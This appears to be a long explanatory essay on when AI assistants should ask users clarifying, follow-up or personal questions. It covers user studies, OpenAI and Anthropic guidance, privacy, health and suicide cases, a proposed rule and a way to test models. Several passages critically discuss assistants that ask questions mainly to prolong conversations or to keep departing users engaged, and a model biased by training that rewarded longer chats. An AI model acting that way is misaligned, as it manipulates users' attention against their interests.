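Familiarity could explain some of the faster reading. A person who has just considered whether to install a lock themselves or hire someone can read a paragraph on installation faster. The reading times also exclude the time people spent answering the questions, so the questions may not have saved time overall.

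Zheng and colleagues think that being asked and getting a personalized answer both contributed. An experiment could separate the two by giving some people personalized recommendations without asking them anything, using preferences they had stated weeks earlier for another purpose. If those people checked as little as the ones who had just answered questions, personalization would be enough to explain the result. If they checked more carefully, the exchange itself would matter.

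It is also unclear whether people would check more or less outside the laboratory. Nobody had to live in the apartment they accepted, and real consequences might make people more careful. But the instructions told participants to compare each recommendation with the requirements, and few assistants tell users to do that. Of the 180 participants, 143 also said they often or always compared options and checked details when using AI.

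### When a question makes the assistant look worse

The participants in that experiment saw well-chosen questions, which they rated about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. A poor question can give users the impression that the assistant has not understood them or is not trying to.

The clearest evidence comes from web search. Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, had 89 people look for information with a search engine that could show a question above its results. Someone planning a vacation in Bellevue, Washington, might see one of these:

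- **Good:** "Which Bellevue are you interested in?"
- **Middling:** "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?"
- **Poor:** "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?"

The poor question is about the wrong Bellevue, and none of its suggested answers lets the user correct it. People clicked on an answer to 26% of the poor questions, 66% of the middling ones and 63% of the good ones. They rated their satisfaction at 3.0 out of 5 after seeing only poor questions, 3.3 after seeing no questions, and about 3.6 after seeing only middling or only good ones. Among people who saw only poor questions, 70% gave a negative rating for helpfulness, compared with 12% of those who saw only good ones. Zou and colleagues do not report whether these differences in ratings were statistically significant.

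A good question only partly made up for an earlier poor one. Satisfaction averaged 2.97 in searches where both questions were poor, 3.04 where a good question followed a poor one, and 3.33 where both were good. The researchers suggest that a bad first impression may last the whole search, though a poor question could also have led people to a worse search.

The evidence on middling questions conflicts. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) reports that they do harm, like poor ones, and that people may be better off with no question. In the study by Zou and colleagues, middling questions satisfied people about as well as good ones. The suggested answers may have helped, because the question about Nebraska came with the reply "No, Bellevue in Washington", so people could correct the mistake with one click.

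These findings probably understate the damage a poor question can do in a chat. A person using a search engine can ignore the question and read the results below it, but a user whose assistant replies with only a question has no answer to read.

A vague question may look like stalling. "Can you tell me more?" could follow almost any message, so it doesn't show that the assistant has understood the user's. If the user has asked about running, "Have you had a knee injury?" at least relates to the topic. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that specific questions work better than generic ones, and that clarification helps most with short, ambiguous searches. It did not test whether people see generic questions as stalling, and there is little direct evidence on that. The closest is from *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), in which ten people preferred ordinary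 open-ended questions to a chatbot's follow-ups. Four of them mentioned the extra time, and two said it was hard to know when to stop the conversation.

People may answer many questions when they can see the purpose of them. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that users were willing to answer an average of 11 to 21 questions to find a particular product. Most continued until they reached it, but some stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant. Even willing users were not always accurate, and between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for.

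People's expectations of the asker also matter. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute described a study in which people answered a chatbot's questions. Several people who had talked to the most basic version of the chatbot were frustrated that it had not seemed intelligent. People may accept a plain question on a form but be disappointed by the same question from something they believe should understand them.

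### Follow-up questions in a survey

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) measured how people respond when a chatbot keeps asking follow-up questions. They surveyed 1,800 people about the country's most important problem, the economy, their preferred news source and their job. One version had no follow-up questions. In another, the chatbot assigned each answer to a category and asked the person to confirm the category. In a further version, it asked people to elaborate or to make an answer more relevant. The chatbot could ask at most one follow-up after each question.

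Requests to elaborate produced more specific and better explained answers about the country's problems and the economy. They did not make the answers more complete or relevant, and most of the added words were ones other respondents also used. The chats averaged 6 minutes, compared with 3 without follow-ups. People found the survey slightly harder, more frustrating and less satisfying, but each rating changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Requests for confirmation had no clear effect on these ratings.

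Follow-up questions probably worsened the experience more than the ratings show, because only people who finished the survey rated it. Without follow-ups, 43 people quit partway, or about 1 in 15. In one of the versions with follow-ups, 88 people quit, or about 1 in 8, but the paper contradicts itself about which version that was. Survey respondents have also agreed to be questioned, so users who came to an assistant for help may be less tolerant.

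The version of the chatbot that asked for more followed up on at least 96% of answers, although nearly all the answers about the country's problems and the economy were already relevant. A person who took a follow-up as a sign that their answer was inadequate would often have been wrong. If an assistant asks for more whatever the user writes, the user also can't tell from its questions which details matter.

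Barari and colleagues conclude that people tend to confirm a chatbot's choice of category even when it is wrong. When the chatbot assigned a news source and asked whether it was right, people agreed 93% of the time, but independent human coders agreed with only 61% of the chatbot's choices. People know what they meant better than a coder does, which could explain some of the gap. However, fewer than 5% of people chose "None of the above", while the coders thought it was the right category for 10% to 40% of answers.

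A user's agreement with an assistant's guess about them is less reliable than it looks. If an assistant asks "So you want a beginner's plan?", a runner who has already completed two races may say yes because that seems close enough. Both can then proceed as if they had understood each other. "Have you run a race before?" is safer because it doesn't offer a guess for the runner to agree with.

### Why the assistant wants to know

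When an assistant asks about health, money or relationships, users wonder why it is asking as well as whether it is competent. The assistant can help by giving a reason, such as "I'm asking because some medicines affect your heart rate when you run."

The evidence that reasons make people more willing to answer is weak. UC Irvine's *Reconciling Personalization with Privacy* describes several kinds of justification an app can offer: why it needs the information, what the user will gain, or how many other people have provided it. In an online study by Bart Knijnenburg and Alfred Kobsa, people used a mock-up of an app that made personalized recommendations. They appreciated the help with deciding what to disclose, but the article warns that reducing people's sense of threat and getting them to disclose more is "not this simple." This may be because a justification also reminds people that there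 is something to worry about.

A higher rate of disclosure would be a poor measure of whether an explanation succeeds. If a user learns why the assistant wants to know about a medicine and decides that a better plan isn't worth disclosing it, the explanation has worked. Telling users that most other people answered might persuade more of them to answer, but it doesn't help them judge whether answering is a good idea for them.

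*Tell Me About Yourself* (2019) cites a study in which people trusted a customer service chatbot more when it told them during the conversation where their information was stored. It also cites a finding that people were less likely to tell a chatbot about sensitive matters, such as financial or health stress, if it had a human-like persona.

That finding seems to conflict with the evidence that chatbots can encourage disclosure by talking about themselves, but people may value different things in a machine. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a person because they believed a machine handles information more securely. A human-like persona could weaken that belief. The same work cites evidence that people disclose more when a chatbot requests items one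 at a time instead of all at once, perhaps because each request seems small. This would help an assistant get answers it needs, but it would work equally well for a company collecting information it doesn't need.

Most people may not care much whether a person or a program is asking. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* asked people whether they would rather discuss personal topics with a chatbot or a person. Of those who answered, 44 saw no great difference, 14 found a chatbot easier and 6 preferred a person. Those who favored the chatbot said that it would not judge them, while some of those who favored a person feared that their information would become part of the chatbot's data. Both views are reasonable, since a chatbot can store what people tell it even if it doesn't judge them.

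Little of this evidence concerns a general assistant whose owner might use conversations to train models or sell advertising. There appears to be no published experiment in which users of the same assistant were asked the same relevant question but knew different things about how the company would use their answers. So it is unclear how far a good reason for asking can overcome distrust of the company.

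### Whether the assistant will remember

People who answer a question may also infer what will happen to their answer after the conversation. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested how a chatbot's promise to remember or forget affects users. In the study, 127 people chatted twice, a day apart, with one of two chatbots. One introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember what they said, and the other as a friendly stranger that would not. The chatbot asked factual questions in one chat, on topics such as music and cooking, and emotional questions in the other, including whether the person had any broken relationships that still caused them pain.

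When the emotional questions came first, people were more comfortable answering the stranger (about 5.9 against 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7). One person who talked to the companion said they would have been more willing to answer if it had started with less personal questions. When the emotional questions came on the second day, after the chat about hobbies, comfort no longer differed significantly. People then enjoyed talking to the companion more (5.7 against 4.8) and were more eager to continue.

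An assistant that remembers may therefore do better starting with easy questions, while a promise to forget can help when someone wants to discuss something painful immediately. The evidence is limited, because only about 30 people tried each combination of chatbot and question order, and the chats lasted around 4 minutes. The promise also made no significant difference to how honest people said they had been or how much they wrote.

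The chatbot's promise to forget was also not quite true. The researchers recorded what everyone wrote for technical checks and word counts, although they did not read it. Participants had no way of knowing this, so their comfort depended on what the chatbot told them rather than on what happened to their words. Users of a commercial assistant similarly have little way of knowing what happens to theirs.

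The researchers told participants what to expect, so the experiment does not show what people assume when an assistant doesn't mention memory. A runner who expects the assistant to remember may take a repeated question about their knee as a sign that it ignored their answer, while one who expects it to forget may be alarmed when it brings up the knee months later. In an earlier study that Cox and colleagues cite, referring to what people had said in previous chats made the chatbot more engaging but also raised privacy concerns.

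## Writing rules for when to ask

Users can rarely check why an assistant asks them something or what happens to their answer, so they depend on the rules its developer has set. A few developers publish these rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* combines general principles with sample conversations, with some replies labeled as compliant and others as violations. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the rules.

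The rules also change. The October 27, 2025 version contains many examples about questions. A year later, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, added guidance on memory and personalization, and removed most of the detailed style guidance. The 2025 examples of friendly questions were in the style chapter, so they may no longer apply to the newest models, but they still show the choices that anyone writing such rules has to make.

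### When to guess and when to ask

In the 2025 text, OpenAI tells the assistant to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. This is the same trade-off as in the value-of-information formula, but without the numbers. The assistant should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it is still unsure, it can ask, state an assumption, take a cautious action, or answer and mention what would improve the answer. It can also ask a question and start work at the same time.

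By default, the assistant should "take a stab" at the request and say what further information would help. It should ask first if the task is too ambiguous or a wrong assumption would do too much harm, such as sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. The table shows how OpenAI applies this to five requests.

| Request | Approved reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for the user's husband | Asks about the tone and any special memories | Writes a generic card |
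| Popular colleges in Rochester | Lists colleges in Rochester, New York, and mentions that the user may mean a different Rochester | Asks which Rochester |
| The roster of "the giants" | Asks which of three teams, or relies on a stored note that the user is a San Francisco Giants fan | Gives the San Francisco roster without any such note |
| What the pill in a blurry photo is for | Asks for the name of the medication | Guesses that it is ibuprofen |
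| Translating code, with only the code as output | Translates it and notes the assumed environment in a comment | Asks which environment the code will run in |

The Rochester and Giants requests are both ambiguous, and a user could correct either mistake in seconds. OpenAI does not explain why the assistant should guess in one case and ask in the other. The likely reason is that most people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the city in New York, while "the Giants" could easily mean a baseball team or a football team. But the rules don't specify how likely an interpretation must be before the assistant should guess, so two careful readers could disagree about whether it should ask in a new case.

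The Valentine's card is harder to reconcile with the preference for a first attempt. OpenAI says the assistant should ask first because a generic card "would not really advance the conversation". Yet when a user wants a tweet about a Mother's Day discount, the approved reply offers three versions and then asks whether to include anything about the brand. The assistant could likewise write a funny card and a romantic one, leave a gap for a shared memory, and ask what to put there. A user in a hurry would then have something to send. The best argument for asking first is that the memory is most of what makes the card worth sending, and only the user can supply it.

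The company also tells the assistant to assume that users have roughly the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. This assumption works for colleges but is risky for a running plan, because the runner with a bad knee is not average. The rule about serious mistakes should catch that case, but only if the model identifies injury as a possibility.

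OpenAI is more cautious when an assistant can act on the user's behalf. In one approved reply, the assistant lists the dates, hotel area and $4,000 budget for a business trip to London and asks the user to confirm them before it books anything. In another, before cleaning up an inbox, it suggests archiving old promotions instead of deleting them. But OpenAI also warns that constant requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. Needless questions would then make users' answers to later ones less reliable.

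OpenAI says the assistant should never ask what a user intends in order to decide whether to refuse a request that might serve an illegal purpose. For example, if someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without suggesting that they plan to build one, the assistant should calculate it, and asking "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" would break this rule. OpenAI gives no reason, but a person with bad intentions would say no, so the question would mostly annoy everyone else.

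### Questions that keep the conversation going

The most relevant rule for engagement is in the section "Have conversational sense", where OpenAI tells the assistant to ask relevant, specific questions that help it tailor the conversation to the user's interests and goals, "not merely to keep the conversation going".

In OpenAI's main example, a user says that a friend is throwing a pizza-making party tonight. The approved reply asks, "Are you making the pizzas from scratch?" The rejected one asks what kind of pizza the user enjoys, which OpenAI calls a preference question that ignores context. The user hasn't requested anything, so neither answer would change what the assistant does for them. The approved question is better because it follows up on what the user said, which is also what made questions likable in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The example separates good rapport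 questions from poor ones, but it doesn't help a model recognize a question meant to drive engagement, which could follow up on the user's words just as closely.

OpenAI's examples about endings are clearer. If a user writes, "That makes a lot of sense, thank you. Talk to you later!", the assistant should say goodbye, and asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?" is a violation. If the user only says thank you, almost the same question is fine, because the user may not be leaving. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to wrap up a conversation that the user has not ended, so "Enjoy!" can be a mistake too. An assistant can avoid both errors by stopping when it has finished its answer.

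But many of the approved replies do add something after the answer. In one, the assistant answers a question about how planets keep circling the sun, then asks whether this makes the user wonder about other aspects of astronomy. In another, it fully explains to a user how apps agree on secret keys, then asks whether the user has ever looked at network traffic with a program called Wireshark. When a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, the assistant says it is, then asks, "Do you have anything special planned?"

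For spoken conversations, OpenAI recommends the opposite. If the user asks a clear, self-contained question, the assistant should typically answer it without a follow-up question. In the example, an answer about the similarity between humans and chimpanzees counts as a violation partly because it ends with "What do you like best about chimpanzees?" That question has much the same purpose as the one about astronomy.

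The two can be partly reconciled. The person musing about orbits may have welcomed conversation, while the person asking about chimpanzees wanted a fact. An unnecessary question is also more awkward in speech, because the user has to listen to it and then answer or leave a silence. But the Independence Day question is as self-contained as the one about chimpanzees. Elsewhere, the company encourages assistants in any live chat to ask whether they have solved the user's problem or whether the user wants more detail. A model could reasonably learn from all these examples to end most replies with a question.

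A closing offer can also be more appropriate in speech than in writing. When a user asks what to consider for a 30th birthday party, the approved spoken reply names a few topics and offers a detailed list, while the rejected one recites seven categories with advice on each. The offer is considerate because a listener can't skim a spoken list, but in a written reply it could look like an attempt to draw another message, since the user already asked for the list.

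A rule's rank matters as well as its wording. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. The rule on clarifying questions is a "guideline", which the context alone can override. The rule against merely keeping a conversation going has "user" authority, so only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override it. The maker of a companion app could therefore instruct the model to keep people chatting, but could not override the "root" rules. One of these forbids relationships that undermine the user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. Another bars the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own.

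### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's 2025 system prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cover clarifying questions in two sentences. Claude should do its best to address a query, "even if ambiguous", before asking for more information. In general conversation, it doesn't always have to ask questions, and when it does, it should try not to overwhelm the person with more than one per response.

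OpenAI's approved reply to the request for a Valentine's card breaks these instructions twice, because it contains no card and asks three questions. Claude should instead write a card and then perhaps ask for a memory to add. The two companies agree about Rochester. On the Giants, Claude would probably give one roster and name the team, or briefly describe all three teams, while OpenAI prefers that the assistant ask a question.

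The Sonnet prompt also tells Claude to search the web for current news without asking for permission. A user who asks about this week's election result would hardly ever refuse a search, so the question would add a message without changing anything.

These instructions apply only in Anthropic's own apps. A product that another company builds on Claude may have no limit on questions. In 2026, Anthropic also began instructing Claude in its prompts not to seek another turn from a user who is ready to end the conversation. OpenAI covers the same situation with an example of a user who signs off, which leaves more to interpretation than a direct prohibition.

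Anthropic also trains Claude on a longer document that it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version relies more on reasons than on fixed rules. It compares Claude to a trusted person who cares about us, whom we return to because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Under it, reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

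For most questions, this standard gives the same result as checking whether the assistant could openly state its reason for asking. Both allow the knee question and rule out the teaser. The standard is harder to apply when someone talks to an assistant every evening and sincerely says they are glad to. In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found that enjoyment and attachment can move in opposite directions, so what users endorse in the first week may differ from what they would endorse later.

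### Teenagers and the age question

An assistant that follows different rules for teenagers has to know who is a teenager, but a teenager who wants the adult version has a reason to lie when asked their age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT moves users to the teen version if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they say they are between 13 and 17.

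Estimating age spares most users a question and is harder to evade with a single false answer. But the system then draws a personal conclusion about everybody, including people who would have preferred to be asked. It will wrongly apply a teenager's restrictions to some adults and fail to apply them to some teenagers. Asking directly makes sense when the estimate is uncertain and the answer would change the reply. The assistant should then ask for as little as possible, such as whether the user is over 18 instead of a date of birth.

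The teen version also changes which questions are appropriate. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings. It can still ask "How did your race go?", but "Did you miss me?" breaks all or most of these rules. Teenagers also get reminders to take breaks, and parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours. OpenAI clarified its principles on how the assistant should relate to teenagers in August 2026. Under the earlier principles, the assistant was already supposed to encourage involving parents and other trusted adults when there is a credible risk.

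With schoolwork, by contrast, the assistant should ask more questions. If a teenager seems to want a shortcut through an assignment, OpenAI's system can redirect them to Study Mode, which uses guiding questions and step-by-step support. These questions help the student think, so they can be worthwhile even when the assistant already has the answer. A student who has solved nine similar problems and only wants to check the tenth may still find them tiresome.

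Under Anthropic's 2025 prompts, Claude should keep the conversation friendly and age-appropriate if it suspects that it may be talking with a minor. It can do that without finding out the user's age, but an adult mistaken for a teenager may never learn why the replies are so cautious.

### Why the setting matters for privacy

People give personal information in one setting and expect it to stay within that setting's norms. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this contextual integrity. In her account, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender shared it. A runner who tells a physiotherapist about a knee injury expects the physiotherapist to use it in treatment. The physiotherapist would break the norm by telling the runner's employer, even if the injury is no secret.

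Norms for sharing personal information are harder to identify with an assistant because people use the same chat window as a tutor, a friend, a doctor and a bank adviser. A sensible default is to treat each answer as given for the request that prompted it. If a user mentions a knee injury when the assistant asks about their running, the assistant can use that answer in next month's running plan, but should not use it in a reply about insurance unless the user brings up the injury.

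OpenAI's 2025 examples show both an easy and a difficult use of memory. Remembering that someone follows the San Francisco Giants avoids a question and would bother hardly anyone. In the other example, a user who is fed up with their job says they are quitting tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. Simply writing the letter is a violation. The approved reply starts by recalling the user's top priorities, saving for a home and having a stable income, and suggests some alternatives.

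A friend who knew about the house might say the same thing, and the warning could prevent an expensive mistake. But the user mentioned the savings in another conversation, did not ask for advice, and may have found a new job since. The assistant could write the letter, because a draft does no harm until the user sends it, and add one question: "Do you have another job lined up? You mentioned saving for a home." The assistant would still be raising the concern, but it would also be saying where it got the information and letting the user correct it.

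Guessing about a user can be worse than asking. In another example, a user on video is wearing traditional clothing and asks for dinner recipes. OpenAI approves of asking which cuisines or ingredients they prefer, and rejects suggestions based on the outfit as presumptuous and potentially offensive. The assistant should use information that people gave it for a similar purpose, but be much more careful with guesses about religion, ethnicity or health, which people may not have chosen to reveal.

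### Asking for less

Data minimization is the principle that an organization should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes it a legal duty and gives health data extra protection. Unlike contextual integrity, which concerns where information may go, data minimization concerns how much to collect.

The principle applies to how an assistant words a question as well as whether it asks. A running plan may depend on whether the user has a condition that limits exercise, but seldom on the diagnosis. If the assistant asks "Is there anything that makes hard exercise risky for you?", the user can say yes without naming an eating disorder or a pregnancy. The assistant can then give a cautious plan and suggest seeing a doctor. But the answer may be too vague to tailor the plan, since a pregnant runner and one with a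 heart condition need different advice. Some people also do not realize that their condition counts.

Sometimes the assistant can give users the information they need to answer the question privately. For example, "Don't do the sprints if you've injured your knee in the past year" doesn't require users to disclose anything, but like a stated assumption, it depends on them noticing it.

The principle also covers what the assistant does with the answer. It can use a health fact in the current conversation without saving it, or ask permission to save it. Asking every time would be a nuisance, so a developer might save ordinary preferences automatically and ask permission only for facts about health, money, sex, religion and similar subjects. This would not have prevented the problem in the resignation example, because wanting to buy a home seems ordinary until the assistant brings it up at a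 bad moment.

Laws on companion chatbots give less guidance on individual questions. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted features that encourage heavier use, but legislators removed that part. A chatbot could therefore give the required reminder and then ask a question that encourages the user to stay.

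### Health and suicide

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the assistant should give medical information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved reply describes the usual cause, lists dehydration, certain medications and other conditions as possible reasons, and explains when to see a doctor. It doesn't ask which medications the user takes, though the answer could make one explanation much more likely.

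The reply is useful immediately, and the user doesn't have to disclose anything. But it leaves the user to work out which cause fits, and someone who started a new blood pressure drug last week might not make the connection. The reply could end with "Have you started or changed any medicine recently?", which would take little effort to answer. HealthBench rewards this kind of context seeking.

Clinical guidance on suicide generally recommends asking directly and in plain words, such as "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Vague questions such as "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" encourage the person to say no. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no study in which asking led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts, though many people worry that the question could put the idea into someone's head.

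OpenAI's approved replies on this subject from 2025 contain no such question. When a user writes that they might actually kill themselves, the reply expresses sympathy, encourages them to contact someone they trust, and gives two ways to reach a crisis line. Asking whether they are considering suicide would be pointless, since they have just said so. It would be more useful to ask whether they are in immediate danger, but the reply already includes instructions for that case, so a person in danger gets the number without having to answer a question first.

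A direct question is more useful when the signs are unclear. In another example, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern and recommends a crisis line without asking what the rope is for. This may baffle a user who needs the rope to tie down furniture for a move, and a suicidal user can deflect a general expression of concern more easily than a plain question. The assistant could give the crisis number and then ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" It should not say where to buy rope until the user has answered.

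The ban on asking about intent does not clearly rule out this question. The ban is part of the rules on illegal behavior, where the assistant would ask to decide whether to refuse. Here it would ask to find out what help the person needs, although the answer would also determine whether it gives directions to a shop.

In another pair of examples, whether an exploratory question is acceptable depends on the user's distress. A user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. If they show no distress, the assistant may ask whether there have been times when the newscasters didn't mention anything related. If they say that it is starting to stress them out, the same reply is faulty because it ignores the distress, and the approved reply recommends talking to a clinician or someone they trust. OpenAI's rules replace questions with referrals as the risk rises, whereas a clinician would often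 ask more.

The difference may be justified because an assistant cannot stay with a person who says yes, assess the danger and arrange care, as a clinician can. The research on asking also covers questions from people and questionnaires more than questions from chatbots. A developer should therefore decide what the assistant will do after a yes, a no or no reply before letting it ask.

### A candidate rule

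A developer could combine these ideas into one rule, which the assistant applies in order:

1. If someone may be in danger, give the most urgent help first, then ask directly about the danger.
2. If the user says goodbye, say goodbye.
3. If the user shares news or feelings without requesting anything, respond to what they wrote. Ask at most one question about it, and only if they seem to want to talk.
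4. If the user requests something, work out which missing facts would change the response. Look for them in the conversation and any files. Use a stored fact only if the user would expect it to come up.
5. If a wrong guess would be easy to correct, make a first attempt, state the assumption, and put any question at the end. Ask first if a wrong guess could do lasting harm or no useful attempt is possible.
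6. Ask for the least personal fact that would settle the matter. Give the reason if the subject is sensitive.
7. After answering, stop. Offer more only if it goes beyond the request and the user may not know that it is possible.

The rule about danger comes before the rule about goodbyes because a goodbye can be a warning. The assistant should ask a question after "Bye, and thanks for everything, you won't hear from me again," but not after "Bye, off to bed." The goodbye rule comes before the remaining rules because a user who is leaving has already shown that they don't want another question.

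**A cover letter.** A user pastes in a job advertisement and a résumé and asks for a cover letter. The assistant has enough to write a useful draft, and the user can easily correct it. Under step 5, it should write the letter, leave a marked space for why the user wants this job, and ask about that at the end. The résumé also shows a two-year gap. The user may have been ill, in prison or caring for a parent, and most letters don't need to explain a gap. Under step 6, it is therefore better to ask "Is there anything you'd like the letter to address?" than "What were you doing in those two years?"

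Without a résumé, the assistant would have to invent the user's experience, and the user might overlook an invented qualification and send it to an employer. So the assistant should ask for the résumé or a few lines about the user's work before writing, much as OpenAI recommends for the Valentine's card.

A user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?" Most adults can take it for a few days, but it can be dangerous for people who take blood thinners, have kidney disease or stomach ulcers, or are in later pregnancy. A wrong guess could do lasting harm, so under step 5 the assistant should ask first. Following step 6, it could ask, "Do you take any other medicines, or have any health conditions? Some make ibuprofen unsafe."

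A reply that lists the exceptions requires no disclosure and still protects users who would close the app rather than answer a question. But some users may not know that their daily tablet is a blood thinner. The assistant can both list the exceptions and ask, by giving the main ones, advising the user to check with a pharmacist if any apply, and then offering to check the names of their other medicines. The best approach depends on how many users would misread the list and how many would leave without answering, so the rule doesn't specify one.

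In one of OpenAI's examples, a user whose father died last year still thinks about him a lot and feels that their friends are tired of hearing about it. The approved reply offers condolences, suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal and several memorial projects, and ends with an offer to listen, but it includes no questions about the father.

Step 3 would lead to a shorter reply. The user has said they want to talk and feel unable to, so "What have you been remembering about him lately?" is a more direct response than a list of activities. They can ignore the question if they only wanted to mention this once. If they write back at length, the assistant can later ask whether anyone else who knew him might like to share memories.

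Under step 7, the assistant stops once it has answered a factual question, such as how similar humans and chimpanzees are. This would rule out asking what the user likes best about chimpanzees, and also the approved question about other aspects of astronomy. A curious user loses little, because they can ask about comets without an invitation. Offering to turn a running plan into a calendar might still be acceptable.

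### Where the rule gives no clear verdict

The bereaved user is also the hardest case over time. Suppose they return every night for two months to talk about their father. Each conversation passes step 3 because the user has raised the subject and wants to talk. The rule applies to one reply at a time, so an assistant using it alone can't tell when these comforting conversations have become a substitute for other people. OpenAI's root rule on real-world ties covers the whole relationship but doesn't specify how many evenings are too many. Memory could help the assistant notice the pattern, but it would require keeping a record of the user's grief.

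Step 5 depends on what "lasting harm" and "easy to correct" mean. A mediocre cover letter is easy to correct until the deadline passes, and the user may never learn that the letter is why they didn't get an interview. Step 4 depends on what the user would expect, and some users would be grateful for the reminder about saving for a home while others would feel watched.

The steps can also conflict. Giving a reason for a sensitive question can reveal something to a person looking over the user's shoulder, or frighten a user who had not thought of the danger. The least personal question may also be the least useful. For example, answering "Do you take any medicines that affect bleeding?" reveals less than listing every medicine, but the user has to know more pharmacology to answer correctly.

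### Fixed limits or judgment

Anthropic's limit of one question per response is easy to follow and check. It prevents the strings of questions that GPT-4 asked when Herlihy and colleagues gave it very vague requests. But it applies equally to useful and useless questions, so an assistant could use its one question for small talk and then guess what medication the user takes.

The limit can also make conversations longer. An intake chat like the one at the Toronto clinic covers 15 questions, which takes 15 exchanges at one question each, while a form would take one. The limit also separates questions whose answers are useful only together, such as those about the treadmill and the icy roads. The assistant could join them with "and", which technically meets the limit but still asks for two facts. Anthropic's wording allows exceptions, since Anthropic tells Claude to try to avoid asking more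 than one question.

Whether a model should use its judgment or follow a strict limit of one question depends on how often it would ask needless questions. Suppose a second question is needed in 10% of conversations, and failing to ask it loses 2 points. The strict limit then loses an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points per conversation. Suppose a model using its judgment always asks the second question when it is needed, but also asks a needless one in 30% of the other conversations, losing 0.5 points each time. It loses an average of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135 points, so judgment is slightly better. If it asks needlessly in 60% of those conversations, it loses 0.27 points and the limit is better.

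Limits make sense for now because models often misjudge when to ask, and because a company may gain from those mistakes. If a model's training rewarded longer conversations, the model is biased toward judging that one more question would help the user, and a general instruction to be considerate may not correct that bias. A ban on trying to keep a user who is leaving does not depend on this judgment.

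Fixed limits suit situations where exceptions are rare and easy to describe. An assistant should not try to stop a user from leaving unless the user may be in danger. It should not withhold part of an answer to get a reply, pretend to have missed someone, or ask for personal data for another party's benefit without saying so. It should use judgment about whether to ask what tone a user wants for a Valentine's card, because the right answer depends on the user and a mistake wastes one message.

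OpenAI's October 2026 revision replaced most of the detailed style guidance with broader values, which rely more on judgment. General values can cover situations that no example anticipated, and they don't teach a model to copy the closing questions in sample replies. But it is harder to hold a company to them, because people can argue about whether an assistant respected human agency, while anyone can see whether it answered "Talk to you later!" with another question. A developer who prefers broad values can still keep the old examples as test cases.

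## Testing whether a model asks well

A developer who has written rules for asking still has to test whether the model follows them. They can start with pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact about the user. For example, one prompt says "Make me a plan to run 10 km", and the other adds "I've never been injured." The model should ask about injuries after the first prompt and go straight to the plan after the second. Other pairs should add a fact that makes no difference, such as a knee injury in a request for a running playlist. The model shouldn't ask about injuries in either case.

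Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts, of which 30 need a question, and gets these results:

| | Question needed | No question needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks | 24 | 21 | 45 |
| Model doesn't ask | 6 | 49 | 55 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The model asks a question on 24 of the 30 prompts that need one (80%). But it asks 45 questions in all, and only 24 of them (53%) are needed. It makes the right choice on 73 of the 100 prompts: 24 where it correctly asks and 49 where it correctly doesn't. A model that never asks would score 70%, because 70 of the prompts don't need a question.

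Accuracy makes the two models look alike because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. If failing to ask loses 2 points and a needless question loses 0.5, the first model loses 6 × 2 + 21 × 0.5 = 22.5 points over the 100 prompts. The model that never asks loses 60, and a model that always asks would lose 35.

The 53% figure also depends on the mix of prompts. In a test made only of pairs like the 10 km one, half the prompts need a question. A model that asks at the same rates would then ask 40 needed questions and 15 needless ones per 100 prompts, so 73% of its questions would be needed. If only one real request in ten needs a question, that falls to 23%. Testers should therefore report how often the model asks when it should (80%) and when it shouldn't (30%), and combine the two rates only when the mix of requests is realistic.

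Borah and colleagues ran into the accuracy problem when they tried to predict which thought-provoking questions people would find useful. Labeling every question useless was right 68.5% of the time, more often than any of their trained predictors, but it could never identify a useful question. A predictor that used the context of the user's message was right 65.2% of the time, but it scored much higher than the label-everything-useless rule (0.63 against 0.41) on a measure that gives useful and useless questions equal weight.

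Their study also shows that the correct answers for such a test can be uncertain. People agreed that 18 of the 93 questions were useful and 39 were not, but reached no consensus on the other 36. People would probably agree more easily that a running plan depends on a knee injury, but any test will include some debatable prompts. Several people should label each prompt, and testers should report the disputed ones separately.

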